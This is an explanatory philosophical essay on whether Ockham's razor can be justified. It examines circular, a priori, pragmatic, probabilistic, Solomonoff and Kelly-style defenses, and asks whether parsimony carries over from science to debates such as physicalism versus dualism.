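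A philosopher could defend the razor by picking the simplest theory in each field, concluding that it is true, and then observing that the simplest theory has been true every time. The record of science is better evidence than this circular one, since a theory that scientists choose for its simplicity can still make false predictions. But accurate predictions show that a theory is true only if we can exclude rivals that make the same predictions, and Huemer suspects that we use the razor to exclude them.

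The philosopher Barnett doubts that using a questionable source to evaluate itself is any worse than using it for other purposes. If Roxanne's fuel gauge is questionable, she should not rely on it for anything, including how much fuel she has. If he is right, someone who thinks the razor's reliability is in question should also stop using it against dualism.

We can check eyesight and memory only by using them or by using other methods that need checking in turn. So if we had to know that a method was reliable before it could give us any other knowledge, we could never meet that requirement for eyesight and memory. Most philosophers would probably rather allow some epistemically circular support than conclude that we know nothing.

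Even so, the externalist's argument cannot convince someone who doubts the razor, because that person will doubt the premises as well. Nor can it restore confidence once there is a specific reason for doubt. If you have evidence that your color vision is faulty, you can't set it aside by looking at some colors and judging that you got them right. Similarly, a materialist who has reason to suspect that the razor misleads us about minds can't dispel that suspicion by citing theories that people chose using the razor.

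### Could the circle have failed?

Yudkowsky accepts that his reasons for the razor are circular. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he says that he relies on simplicity because it has usually worked, and that assuming a simple universe lets him see why. He doesn't think this makes all circular arguments equally good. For example, someone could write on a sheet of paper that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Nothing connects the writing with the mass of helium, so if the second claim were true it would be by coincidence.

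By contrast, Yudkowsky thinks there is a plausible story about how our preference for simplicity came to match the world. Natural selection would have eliminated creatures whose expectations were badly wrong. He also thinks he could find reason to give up the razor. If the future stopped resembling the past, he would start to question the principle that it will. He distinguishes refusing to examine an assumption from examining it with the best reasoning one has, even if that reasoning depends on the assumption.

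This suggests testing whether a circular argument for a method is harmless by asking whether the method could have failed by its own standards. The razor passes this test, unlike the sheet of paper, because if simpler theories had regularly made false predictions, the simplest explanation of that record would be that simplicity is a poor guide.

An anti-razor, the principle that we should prefer the more complicated hypothesis, other things being equal, helps show how much the test achieves. Yudkowsky imagines beings who reason this way and also expect that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep using a method that never seems to work, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

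They have a point by their own standards. The record of the anti-razor is one of failure. On one hypothesis it always fails, and on another it fails until tomorrow and then succeeds. The second is more complicated, so they prefer it and expect success. If the anti-razor had always succeeded, they would expect it to start failing. Someone who judges each principle by its own standard will therefore expect the following:

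| Record so far | Razor, judged by the razor | Anti-razor, judged by the anti-razor |
|---|---|---|
| Success | It will keep succeeding | It will start failing |
| Failure | It will keep failing | It will start succeeding |

The razor and the anti-razor could each have failed its own test, but given the actual record, both pass. The razor passes because it has worked, and the anti-razor passes because it hasn't. We naturally think the razor's way of passing is better, but that judgment already assumes that past success is a sign of future success.

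One difference between the razor and the anti-razor doesn't depend on this assumption. Huemer observes that for any phenomenon there is a simplest theory, or several tied for simplest, but no most complicated one. Our imaginary beings should prefer "it succeeds from tomorrow, except on Tuesdays" to "it succeeds from tomorrow", and should then look for a further exception, so they can never settle on a hypothesis. This is a defect in the anti-razor, but some rivals to the razor avoid it, such as a principle that favors theories with exactly seven basic laws.

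The appeal to natural selection can't settle the question, since we accept that theory partly because it explains so much so simply. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and says he is trying to get as close to the truth as he can, not to win over an "ideal philosopher of perfect emptiness" who starts without any principles. His account gives people who already use the razor good reason not to be embarrassed by this circularity, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to adopt the razor.

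### A self-evident principle

Swinburne thinks the razor needs no further justification because it is true a priori. He argues that infinitely many theories fit any evidence, and that some of them make quite different predictions about the future. Unless we may favor the simpler ones, Swinburne (2012) writes in *Bayes, God, and the Multiverse*, "we can make no inferences beyond our evidence".

Swinburne (2010), in *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe*, describes a rival to Einstein's general relativity. The rival makes the same predictions about everything astronomers have observed so far, but it predicts that gravity will work differently from tomorrow, when the galaxies reach a certain average distance apart. Swinburne thinks general relativity is clearly more probable, and that this must be because it has one set of equations and the rival has two.

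Swinburne argues that general relativity's better fit with the rest of physics can't be the reason either, because we could adjust the rest of physics in the same way, and the adjusted rival would fit better with that. In his 1997 lecture on simplicity, quoted by Apologetics315 (2013), he concludes that either science is irrational in how it judges theories or "the principle of simplicity is a fundamental synthetic a priori truth". A synthetic truth is one that doesn't follow from the meanings of words alone. In his view, this one has to be a priori because any attempt to learn it from the history of science would presuppose it.

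Yudkowsky uses a similar rival to show that the record can't establish the razor. Swinburne adds that we are nevertheless right to dismiss the rival, and asks what must be true for us to be right. His argument shows that we can't keep our ordinary judgments about evidence while rejecting every preference for simplicity, but it gives someone who doubts those judgments no reason to accept them.

Göhner, Kaiser and Suhm (2008), in *Is Simplicity an Adequate Criterion of Theory Choice?*, deny that simplicity has the central role Swinburne gives it. They argue that scientists depend much more on the theories they already accept. For example, the bending of starlight by the sun was important evidence for general relativity because it conflicted with classical physics, and physicists need much accepted theory to build a particle detector. This seems right about how scientists work, but they first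 had to choose the accepted theories over rivals. *Simplicity and natural theology* proposes that what is right about simplicity follows from a more basic criterion of coherence. If so, the razor would not be fundamental, but a defender of coherence would likewise have to explain why coherent theories are more likely to be true.

Yudkowsky objects that calling the razor "a priori" doesn't explain why it works. If the brain could produce truths without looking at the world, he asks, why couldn't a thirsty hunter-gatherer use this ability to find water? Swinburne has a fairly good reply. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Justification* explains that he thinks there are facts about how probable one proposition makes another, which depend only on what the propositions say. Knowing such a fact is more like knowing that a conclusion follows from its premises than like knowing where to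 find water.

But if the razor is only a fact about how probable some propositions make others, we can still ask why people who follow these probabilities should end up with true beliefs more often than people who don't. If the answer is that the world happens to be simple, we need to know how Swinburne could have learned that without observing the world.

Another problem is how to tell a self-evident principle from one that someone merely finds obvious. In 1947 Quine and the philosopher Nelson Goodman rejected abstract objects because of an intuition they said they could not justify by anything more ultimate. A believer in abstract objects could report the opposite intuition. Reid thought a faculty he called common sense tells us which first principles to trust. But the only available reason to trust common sense seems to be that it is common sense to do so.

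### Using what works

We might defend the razor as something we have practical reason to use, rather than as a guide to the truth. Alston once defended our basic ways of forming beliefs this way. We can't look into any question without some way of forming beliefs, and it would be extremely hard to give up the ones we have. We also have no reason to replace them, since nobody could give a noncircular defense of the replacements. This is sensible, but a skeptic can accept all of it and still deny that we have reason to think our beliefs are true. The defense also fits the razor less well than it fits eyesight, because a philosopher could easily stop counting dualism's nonphysical sensations against it.

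A bolder version of the pragmatic reply is that the right principles are the ones whose followers do better. The difficulty is defining "better" in a way that settles which principles to choose.

One proposal is that a rational person should never choose an option certain to leave them worse off than an available alternative. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 0.6 chance of rain tomorrow and a 0.6 chance of no rain. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. She has spent $1.20 and will get back exactly $1, so she should make her probabilities add up to 1.

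This rules out Alice's beliefs but not the anti-razor. Someone who gives general relativity a probability of 0.9 and its rival 0.1 is safe from such losses, and so is someone who reverses the numbers. The requirement doesn't support the razor because it permits far too many beliefs.

Another proposal is to try different principles and keep the ones that do best in the long run. This can work where we see the results and can try again after a mistake, as with weather forecasts, but nobody ever finds out whether there are nonphysical sensations that cause nothing. A third proposal is to use whatever has worked so far, but this brings back the rival hypothesis that it will stop working tomorrow. We would need a reason to think that whatever made the principle successful in the past is still present in the new case. That reason can't just be another past success, and it will probably rest on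 some preference for simple explanations.

### The company of induction and deduction

Induction, the expectation that the future will resemble the past, is in the same position as the razor. If we defend it by saying that the future has always resembled the past, we are relying on induction. Probability theory doesn't remove the problem, because what we should infer from evidence depends on what we believed beforehand. Yudkowsky gives the example of an urn from which you have drawn three red balls and six white ones. If you began by thinking that the proportion of red could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, and that it stays fixed as you draw, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If you began by thinking that the urn held ten balls of each color, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the chance is 7/11.

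Deduction has the same problem. The rule modus ponens lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B". Suppose we defend the rule by arguing that if it never leads from truths to a falsehood, then we may use it, that it never does, and that therefore we may use it. This argument itself uses modus ponens, so someone who doesn't already reason this way could accept both premises without drawing the conclusion.

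Nobody can defend the razor without relying on it, but that isn't a sufficient reason to reject it. If it were, we would have to reject induction and deduction as well, and then we couldn't trust the argument against the razor.

The lack of a noncircular defense for deduction and other basic methods of inference doesn't show that the razor is as secure as they are, since crystal-ball gazing lacks one too. The razor is clearly weaker than deduction in one way. We can't describe a situation in which A and "if A, then B" are true but B is false, whereas we can easily describe one in which the simpler hypothesis is false, such as a break-in by two burglars that could be explained by one.

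The comparison with induction is closer. When we expect emeralds to stay green, and not to turn out blue from 2050 on, we rely on past cases but also choose the simpler generalization. If Swinburne is right that we can't make any prediction without doing this, some preference for simplicity is as secure as induction.

But the preference we need for this purpose is for simple laws. General relativity and its rival include the same stars and galaxies and differ only in how many sets of equations govern them, so the example gives us no reason to prefer theories with fewer kinds of things. Swinburne does have an example about the number of things. Three pages in similar handwriting turn up in an ancient library and form one continuous argument. He thinks it is more probable that one philosopher wrote all three than that three philosophers each wrote out the same argument and a different page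 of each copy survived. This is surely right, but we also know that people rarely hit on the same argument independently, and that pages rarely survive in such a convenient pattern. Swinburne wants us to set this background knowledge aside, and it is hard to say how confident we would then be in a single author.

Huemer suggests that one might avoid circularity by using other forms of simplicity to defend ontological parsimony. Someone who accepts that simple laws are more probable, perhaps because induction requires it, would not be assuming the conclusion. They would still need an argument from simple laws to fewer things, and the two can conflict, as when astronomers kept the laws simple by adding a planet, Neptune.

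## Can probability theory or learning theory justify the razor?

Several philosophers and mathematicians have tried to derive the razor from mathematics that its critics already accept. If they succeeded, nobody would have to defend the razor by its own track record. Their mathematics is sound, so their arguments should be judged by how much they have to add to it to reach the razor.

### A floor but no ceiling

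Someone following the anti-razor could never settle on a hypothesis, because any phenomenon has a simplest theory but no most complicated one. What Huemer calls the boundary asymmetry account is an attempt to derive the razor from this asymmetry.

Suppose we can measure complexity in whole numbers. Let C1 be the claim that the true theory has complexity 1, C2 the claim that it has complexity 2, and so on. Exactly one of these claims is true, so their probabilities must add up to 1:

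P(C1) + P(C2) + P(C3) + ... = 1

Infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1, so the probabilities have to shrink toward 0 as complexity grows. One way to arrange this is P(Ci) = 1/2^i, which makes each degree of complexity twice as probable as the next (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on).

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, proposed a prior of this sort for scientific laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave a law a prior of 2^(-k), where k adds up the order and degree of the law's differential equation and the sizes of its coefficients. This makes a straight-line law more probable than a parabolic one. Karl Popper objected that a straight line is a parabola y = a + bx + cx² with c = 0, so "the law is a line" entails "the law is a parabola", and a claim can't be more probable than something it entails. Jeffreys's defenders can avoid the contradiction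 by requiring that c is not 0 in a parabola, so that no law has two degrees of complexity at once.

Even with this repair, the axioms of probability don't require the probabilities to fall at every step. The following assignment also adds up to 1:

- C1 to C9 have a probability of 0.01 each, or 0.09 in total.
- C10 has a probability of 0.9.
- C11 has 0.005, C12 has 0.0025, and so on, or 0.01 in total.

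On this assignment, complexity 10 is ninety times as probable as complexity 1. The axioms constrain only the tail. For example, at most a hundred degrees of complexity can have a probability of 0.01 or more, so every degree beyond some point must have less, but that point could be anywhere. Most real disputes are about small numbers, such as whether there were one or two burglars, and the axioms don't determine which of those is more probable.

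Huemer says that a peak at C10 would look arbitrary, since we would wonder what was special about 10. This is true, but a dislike of arbitrary peaks is very close to the preference for simplicity we were trying to justify.

The argument also proves too much. One participant in the online discussion *Is Simplicity Truth Indicative* observes that we could just as well order hypotheses by how many "nots" they contain. That number starts at zero and has no upper limit, so the probabilities must tend to 0 as it increases. But this is no reason to think that a hypothesis with one "not" is more likely to be true than a hypothesis with two.

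### A smaller share for each

Even if the world is no more likely to be simple than complex, a simple theory could be more probable than a complex one because there are fewer simple theories to divide the probability among. Huemer calls this the numerousness account.

Suppose a town has 20 known burglars, and either one or two of them committed a break-in. There are 20 possible lone culprits and 190 possible pairs. If one burglar and two burglars are equally probable, and there is no other evidence, each burglar has a probability of 0.5/20 = 0.025 of having acted alone. Each pair has a probability of 0.5/190, or about 0.0026. So the hypothesis that Jones did it alone is more than nine times as probable as the hypothesis that Jones did it with Brown.

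The theory that Jones acted alone keeps its advantage even if burglars usually work in pairs. If the probability that there were two burglars is 0.8, each of the 20 possible lone culprits has a probability of 0.2/20 = 0.01, and each possible pair has about 0.0042. So someone can prefer simple theories without believing that nature is probably simple. Huemer thinks there is some reason to expect complex theories to outnumber simple ones in general, since each added entity could have many different characteristics.

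This argument favors some specific theories over others. It doesn't make "there was one burglar" more probable than "there were two", because we began by treating those as equally probable. Philosophers who appeal to the razor usually compare similarly broad claims, such as that there is one basic kind of thing or that there are two.

The argument also depends on dividing the probability between degrees of complexity before dividing it between theories. Someone could instead give each of the 210 possible culprits or pairs the same probability. Jones alone would then be as probable as Jones with Brown, and the probability of two burglars would be 190/210, or about 0.9. We could use police records to decide which division is better, but we have no such records for laws of nature. If we divide by complexity first, we have already decided to give each simple theory more probability than each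 complex one.

### Sharper predictions

Huemer thinks the most promising account concerns likelihoods rather than priors. A simple theory usually fits fewer possible observations than a complex one, so it gains more support when one of those observations occurs.

Suppose an experiment has four possible results, E1 to E4. A simple theory S allows only E1 and E2 and makes them equally probable. A complex theory C allows all four and makes them equally probable. E1 has a probability of 1/2 on S and 1/4 on C, so by Bayes' theorem, observing E1 doubles the odds of S against C. If the two theories started out equally probable, S now has a probability of 2/3. S gets this advantage by ruling out E3 and E4, and observing either would have refuted it.

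The usual scientific example is fitting a curve to measurements. Let LIN be the hypothesis that y = a + bx, and PAR the hypothesis that y = a + bx + cx², where c is not 0. LIN has two adjustable parameters, a and b, which are numbers the hypothesis leaves open, and PAR has three. If we measure y at three values of x, some parabola will pass as close as we like to all three points, wherever they fall. A straight line will fit only if the third point is in line with the other two.

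Suppose that, after the first two measurements, our instrument could record the third point in any of ten positions, and PAR makes all ten equally probable. LIN allows only one of them. If the point is recorded there, its probability was 1 on LIN and 1/10 on PAR, so the odds of LIN against PAR increase tenfold.

Additional entities often work like additional parameters. When the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier posited Neptune to explain the motion of Uranus, he could adjust the new planet's mass and orbit to fit the observations. Huemer says that with 83 new planets, Le Verrier would have had 166 parameters to adjust. He could then have accommodated a far greater range of motions, so the fit would have been less impressive.

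One might ask why we should compare whole families of curves rather than a particular line and a particular parabola. If both pass close to the data, each has a likelihood close to 1, so the line has no advantage in likelihood. Huemer replies that the advantage reappears in the priors, because specifying the parabola takes three numbers and specifying the line takes only two. If each number has ten equally probable values, the particular line has 1/100 of the prior probability of LIN, and the particular parabola has 1/1000 of the prior probability of PAR. If LIN and PAR have equal priors, the line is again favored by ten to one.

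Huemer also gives an everyday example suggesting that simplicity itself isn't what counts. Suppose your lamp and your computer, the only devices you have on, go off at the same moment. A power failure explains this much better than a burned-out bulb and a computer crash, because two separate faults could have happened at any two times. Now suppose you left both devices on, went away for six months, and found them off when you returned. A power failure is still the simpler hypothesis. But power failures are short, so one would need to have started just before you came home, whereas the bulb and the computer could have failed at any time in those six months. The two separate faults are now more probable, and it would be arbitrary to give the power failure extra credit for being simpler.

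The advantage also depends on how a complex theory spreads its probability. If C gives E1 a probability of 0.7 and each of the other results 0.1, then E1 favors C over S, even though C allows more results. Huemer claims only that the simpler theory has a higher average likelihood over the results that each theory allows.

Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, raises a more basic objection in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity* (2007). He argues that even odds between a simple and a complex theory are already biased toward simplicity. The complex theory can be true in more ways, so each of those ways gets less probability. In the example with four results, S can be true in two ways, one for each result it allows, and C can be true in four. Even odds give each way of S being true a probability of 1/4, and each way of C being true 1/8.

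Someone who instead gives each of the six ways a probability of 1/6 starts with odds of two to one in favor of C. E1 doubles the odds of S against C, which makes the theories equally probable. So E1 supports S over C whatever the priors are, but whether S is now more probable than C depends on the priors, which the likelihood argument doesn't supply.

Statisticians have another reason to limit the number of parameters. Measurements contain random errors, and a curve with many parameters will bend to fit the errors as well as the underlying pattern, which makes its predictions worse. To prevent this overfitting, the Akaike information criterion deducts one point from the logarithm of a model's likelihood for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion deducts half the logarithm of the number of data points, which is about 2.3 points for 100 measurements. If a parabola scores 2 points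 higher than a line on 100 measurements before these deductions, the Akaike criterion selects the parabola and the Bayesian criterion selects the line.

One defense of both criteria, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that they serve different aims, accurate prediction for the Akaike criterion and probable truth for the Bayesian one. The argument from overfitting supports a preference for simplicity only when the aim is prediction, since a simple model can predict better even when we know the truth is complex. Accurate prediction isn't always enough. In *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, Mayo-Wilson and Kelly (2010) point out that the number of ashtrays in a region might predict its cancer rate very well, but we would be wrong to infer that banning ashtrays would prevent cancer.

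### Shorter programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed a prior for predicting any sequence of observations. We first write the observations as a string of 0s and 1s. The hypotheses are then computer programs that print such strings, and a program that is L digits long gets a weight of 2^(-L). This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin L times. A ten-digit program has a weight of 1/1024, and a twenty-digit program has a weight of about one in a million. The probability of a string x is the sum of the weights of the programs that print it:

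Q(x) = sum of 2^(-length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

If p already prints x, we don't count longer programs that merely add digits to p. To predict the next digit, we compare Q for the string followed by 0 with Q for the string followed by 1.

Suppose we have seen 01 repeated five hundred times. The program "print 01 forever" might be 20 digits long. The program "print 01 five hundred times, then print 1 forever" has to include the number five hundred and a further instruction, so it might be 35 digits long. The first program would then have 2^15, or 32,768, times the weight of the second. If no other programs mattered, the probability that the next digit is 0 would be about 0.99997. Swinburne's rival to general relativity, on which gravity changes tomorrow, seems to get a lower prior because its program also has to specify when the change occurs.

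A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) describes it as a "universal objective measure of complexity" that lets us quantify the razor. But a program's length depends on the programming language, since one language might have a short command for something that takes many lines in another.

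The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. A universal language is one in which we can write any program that a computer could run. Let K_A(x) and K_B(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs for x in two universal languages, A and B. The theorem states that K_A(x) and K_B(x) never differ by more than a constant c, which doesn't depend on x. To prove this, we write a program in A that translates programs written in B. Putting this translator in front of a program in B gives a program in A that is longer only by the length of the translator. We then do the same in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer translator.

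If c is 100, the choice of language hardly affects the complexity of a string a million digits long. But 100 extra digits reduce a program's weight by a factor of 2^100, which is more than a million trillion trillion. Since c can also be as large as we like, the choice of language can determine which hypothesis is favored when data are few. Solomonoff looked for a neutral computer for a long time, but eventually accepted that the choice is subjective.

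The language problem concerns whether there is one objective measure of simplicity. Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher of science, asks whether the theory gives us any reason to prefer simplicity in the first place. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, sets out an argument that many writings on the subject suggest:

1. Solomonoff's prediction methods prefer simplicity.
2. Solomonoff's prediction methods are reliable in essentially every case.

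Therefore, prediction methods that prefer simplicity are reliable in essentially every case.

Premise 2 rests on a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Suppose the data come from a process that follows a computable rule, one that a computer could work out, possibly with an element of chance. Let W be the weight that Solomonoff's prior gives this rule. If we measure errors on a logarithmic scale, the expected total error over any number of predictions is at most −log₂ W. For a rule with a weight of 2^(-50), that limit is 50. Because the total stays finite even over infinitely many predictions, the errors must shrink toward 0.

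Sterkenburg answers that this does not depend on favoring simplicity. Anyone who spreads their belief over a list of rules and updates by Bayes' theorem assigns the data a weighted average of the probabilities that the rules assign it. So if the true rule has a weight of 1/1000, their probability for the data is never less than a thousandth of what the true rule gives. This limits their total error to log₂ 1000, or about 10. For any list that includes the true rule with weight W, the limit is −log₂ W, whether or not the weights favor simple rules.

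A result from 2013 by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter makes the connection exact. Each universal computer gives one of Solomonoff's prediction methods. These turn out to be the same methods as those of Bayesians who give some weight to every computable rule, provided that a computer can approximate the weights. Sterkenburg can therefore restate the argument:

1. These prediction methods assume that the data come from a computable rule.
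2. These prediction methods are reliable if the data come from a computable rule.

So they are reliable if their assumption is true. In Sterkenburg's words, "We got out what we put in, after all."

For example, a person could assign probability 0.9 to the rule that repeats 01 until the trillionth digit and then prints 1 forever, and spread the remaining 0.1 over all the other computable rules. The theorem applies even to this preference, perverse as it looks. If the string goes on repeating 01, the person will make a bad mistake after the trillionth digit and then recover. Both they and someone who starts with short programs are reliable in the theorem's sense, so the theorem gives us no reason to prefer short programs.

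We can't be sure that nature follows a computable rule, but such rules may still matter because any prediction method we could use has to be computable. In 2016 Sterkenburg suggested that Solomonoff's method might be the best we can do, because it will eventually predict as well as any computable method.

However, Solomonoff's own method isn't computable. Hilary Putnam published the basic argument in 1963. Suppose that some computable method eventually learns every computable pattern. We can then construct a string by writing, at each step, the digit to which the method assigns the lower probability. The string is computable because the method is, but the method never learns to predict it, so no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that there can be no universal method of prediction.

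We could use a computable approximation to Solomonoff's method, but this makes the language problem harder to answer. Defenders say the choice of language doesn't matter because the predictions agree in the long run. Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that different computable approximations don't always come to agree. Defenders therefore can't rely on eventual agreement if they want a method that we could actually use.

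### Fewer changes of mind

Kelly aims to show that the razor is the most efficient way of looking for the truth, even if the truth turns out to be complex. Kelly doesn't try to show that the simplest theory is probably true. The abstract of Kelly's talk *Ockham's Razor and the Highway to the Truth* (2004) compares a fixed preference for simplicity to a broken thermometer that always gives the same reading and so gives no information about the temperature.

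Suppose again that we want to know whether a law is a line or a parabola, and that our measurements become more precise over time. No bend will ever show if the law is a line, whereas a parabola's bend will eventually show, though a slight one could take arbitrarily long to detect. Kelly calls things like this bend empirical effects, and assumes that there are only finitely many to find.

We want a method that eventually settles on the true theory, whatever it is. Someone who follows the razor has one: they say "line" until they detect a bend, and then say "parabola". But this isn't the only one. Someone could begin with "parabola", switch to "line" if no bend has shown by the thousandth measurement, and switch back if a bend shows later. Both people will get to the truth, but they may change their minds a different number of times on the way:

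| What happens | Changes of mind, starting with "line" | Changes of mind, starting with "parabola" |
|---|---|---|
| No bend ever shows | 0 | 1 |
| A bend shows after the thousandth measurement | 1 | 2 |
| A bend shows before the thousandth measurement | 1 | 0 |

The person who starts with "parabola" has to change their mind once more than the person who follows the razor if the true law is a line, and may have to do so if it is a parabola. They can't avoid this by refusing to give up "parabola", because they would then never reach the truth if the law is a line.

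Kelly proves a general version of this. On his version of the razor, we should accept the simplest theory that fits the data or else suspend judgment, and once we accept a theory, we should keep it as long as it remains the simplest. Methods that always follow both rules are efficient, which means that no other method guaranteed to reach the truth does better in the worst case, at any level of complexity. Methods that break either rule do worse in the worst case at every level. This holds when we judge methods by how often they change their answers, how late those changes come and how many false answers they give. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly extend the result to methods that choose theories partly by chance.

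Kelly's theorem doesn't depend on a choice of language. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, illustrates this with the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the rival hypothesis that those first observed from 2050 on are blue. Someone with an unusual vocabulary could perhaps state the rival in fewer words. But if they start with the rival and new emeralds are still green in 2050, they will have to give it up, and they may have to change their minds again if blue emeralds turn up later. Someone who starts with "green" will have to change their mind at most once.

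The theorem depends on comparing worst cases, and on average the razor can do worse. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that a bend shows before the thousandth measurement, a 0.1 chance that it shows later, and a 0.2 chance that there isn't one. Someone who starts with "line" can expect 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 changes of mind, while someone who starts with "parabola" can expect 0.2 + (2 × 0.1) = 0.4. Kelly shows that the razor leads to fewer expected changes here only if the chance of an early bend is below one half. Assuming this in every such case would mean assuming that the world is probably simple, which he wants to avoid.

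In an online discussion, *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, one critic objects that Kelly seems to have designed the rules to favor the razor by assuming the worst possible case. In the online notebook *Occam's Razor* (2016), a friend of Kelly's prefers his defense to nearly all others, but finds his definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling. Preparing for the worst case is reasonable if we have no idea how probable the alternatives are, but it is hard to see why we should ignore those probabilities when we do have some idea of them.

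The theorem compares methods over a whole course of inquiry and doesn't assign a probability to the theory we hold today, so it doesn't show that the simplest theory is probably true. Suppose excellent evidence from elsewhere gives a 0.99 chance that the law has a slight bend we can't yet detect. The theorem still holds, and the efficient method still chooses a line or suspends judgment. So its choice of a line is no evidence that the law is a line.

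Fitzpatrick thinks this is a serious problem because we stake lives on scientific theories. When engineers judge an aircraft safe, they rely on the principles of aerodynamics to hold tomorrow. It would not reassure the passengers to learn that engineers who accept these principles will change their minds as few times as possible on the way to the truth. Kelly replies that efficient inquirers should really believe the theories they choose, since those who hold back will take longer to settle on the truth. But this is a practical reason to commit to a theory, and we would still need evidence that its predictions will come true.

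Kelly's defense also requires that some method could eventually find the truth. If two theories make the same predictions about everything anyone will ever observe, as Smart thought materialism and epiphenomenalism do, no method is guaranteed to find the truth, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### Priors, likelihoods and policies

These arguments do not combine into a single stronger one. The advantage of the line over the parabola, for example, can appear in the likelihoods or in the priors, depending on whether we compare families of curves or particular curves. Crediting the line for both would count the same advantage twice. The efficiency theorem affects neither the likelihoods nor the priors, because it supports a way of conducting an inquiry.

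| Argument | What it supports | What the mathematics shows | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A prior, but only in the tail | Probabilities tend to 0 as complexity grows without limit | A reason to rule out peaks at higher degrees of complexity |
| Numerousness | A prior for specific theories | The more theories share a given probability, the less each gets on average | A reason to divide probability by degree of complexity first |
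| Likelihood | A likelihood | A theory that allows fewer results gains more, on average, when one of them occurs | Priors that don't cancel the gain |
| Solomonoff | A prior | The choice of language changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, and the predictions are reliable if the data follow a computable rule | A choice of language, and a reason other than reliability to favor short programs |
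| Efficiency (Kelly) | A policy of inquiry | Following the razor minimizes changes of mind in the worst case | Effects that eventually show themselves, and a reason to focus on the worst case |

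## Does a justification that works in science carry over to metaphysics?

The arguments from probability and learning theory are most convincing when the examples come from science and everyday life, such as curves, planets and burglars. Smart and the nominalists use the razor in disputes that no measurement seems able to settle. When philosophers give a reason for trusting it there, it is usually that scientists trust it too. Huemer asks whether this is a good reason. His argument is roughly this:

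1. If parsimony is a sign of truth in science, there is some reason why it is.
2. The leading candidates for that reason are the record of science, the boundary argument, the numerousness argument and the likelihood argument.
3. None of them applies to the dispute between physicalists and dualists, or to the dispute between nominalists and realists about universals.
4. These are typical of the disputes in which philosophers appeal to parsimony.

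Therefore, until someone shows otherwise, we should presume that parsimony is not evidence in typical philosophical disputes.

Opponents can overturn this presumption by finding a fifth reason that applies, or by finding other philosophical disputes to which one of the four applies. Huemer also allows that if nobody could explain why parsimony works in science, it might be reasonable to trust it in philosophy without an explanation. But there are several explanations, and he thinks none of them carries over.

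The argument from the razor's success in science is the easiest to set aside, because philosophers have no comparable record of successful predictions, or even of agreement. We could still argue by induction from science to philosophy, but the strength of that inference depends on how alike the two are, and we can't tell which differences matter until we know why the razor works in science.

### Counting kinds of substance

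The boundary argument needs an endless series of theories, such as one new planet, two new planets, and so on. Huemer denies that physicalism (materialism) and dualism are steps in such a series. The usual sort of physicalist agrees with dualists that there are both mental and physical states, but disagrees about how they are related. Huemer counts four main answers to that question: physicalism, dualism, idealism (everything is mental), and neutral monism (mind and matter are both aspects of something more basic).

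The numerousness argument favors simple theories only if there are fewer of them than complex ones, so that each gets a larger share of the probability. Huemer counts three theories with one basic kind of thing (physicalism, idealism and neutral monism) and one with two (dualism). If each group gets a probability of 1/2, divided equally among its theories, physicalism gets 1/6 and dualism gets 1/2. Huemer doesn't conclude that dualism is more probable, because he thinks any way of grouping these theories is too arbitrary to be informative.

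One critic replies that Huemer counts only the theories that philosophers now defend. Prior probabilities have to cover everything that might be true before we look at the evidence, and there might be many kinds of substance. With four possible kinds, there are four theories with one kind and six with two, so each one-kind theory gets 1/8 and each two-kind theory gets 1/12. The boundary argument also applies, since a theory could always posit one more kind.

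This reply can make physicalism more probable than dualism, but whether it does, and by how much, depends on how many kinds we count as possible. With *n* possible kinds there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so physicalism starts out (*n* − 1)/2 times as probable as dualism. That is 1/2 if there are two possible kinds, 1.5 if there are four and 50 if there are 101. Choosing a number means deciding whether biological substances, numbers and angels are separate candidates, which brings back the problem of classifying things before we count them. Like any numerousness argument, the calculation also depends on dividing the probability among levels of complexity before dividing it among theories. Idealism gains exactly as much as physicalism, so a physicalist would still need another argument against idealists.

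### What would count against physicalism?

Huemer favors the likelihood argument, on which a simple theory gains support when results that only its rival allows don't occur. In the case of the mind, this support depends on what physicalism rules out, and Huemer says it rules out almost nothing.

Suppose neuroscientists discover that people are in pain when certain nerve fibers, the C-fibers, are active. A dualist will posit a law linking this activity to pain, and a physicalist will say that pain is this activity, or depends wholly on it. If the discovery had concerned D-fibers instead, both would have adjusted their theories in the same way, so it seems to favor neither theory.

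Huemer's critic replies that the relevant evidence is that pain goes with any particular kind of brain activity at all, not which kind it goes with. Type physicalists, who hold that each type of mental state is a type of physical state, have to predict this, but dualists don't. Suppose pain might go with any of ten kinds of brain activity. Type physicalism gives each a probability of 1/10. If dualism leaves a 1/2 chance that pain goes with no particular kind, it gives each of the ten only 1/20. Finding that pain goes with C-fibers would then double the odds of type physicalism against dualism. Huemer is right that finding D-fibers would have done the same, but finding no regular connection would have counted heavily against type physicalism.

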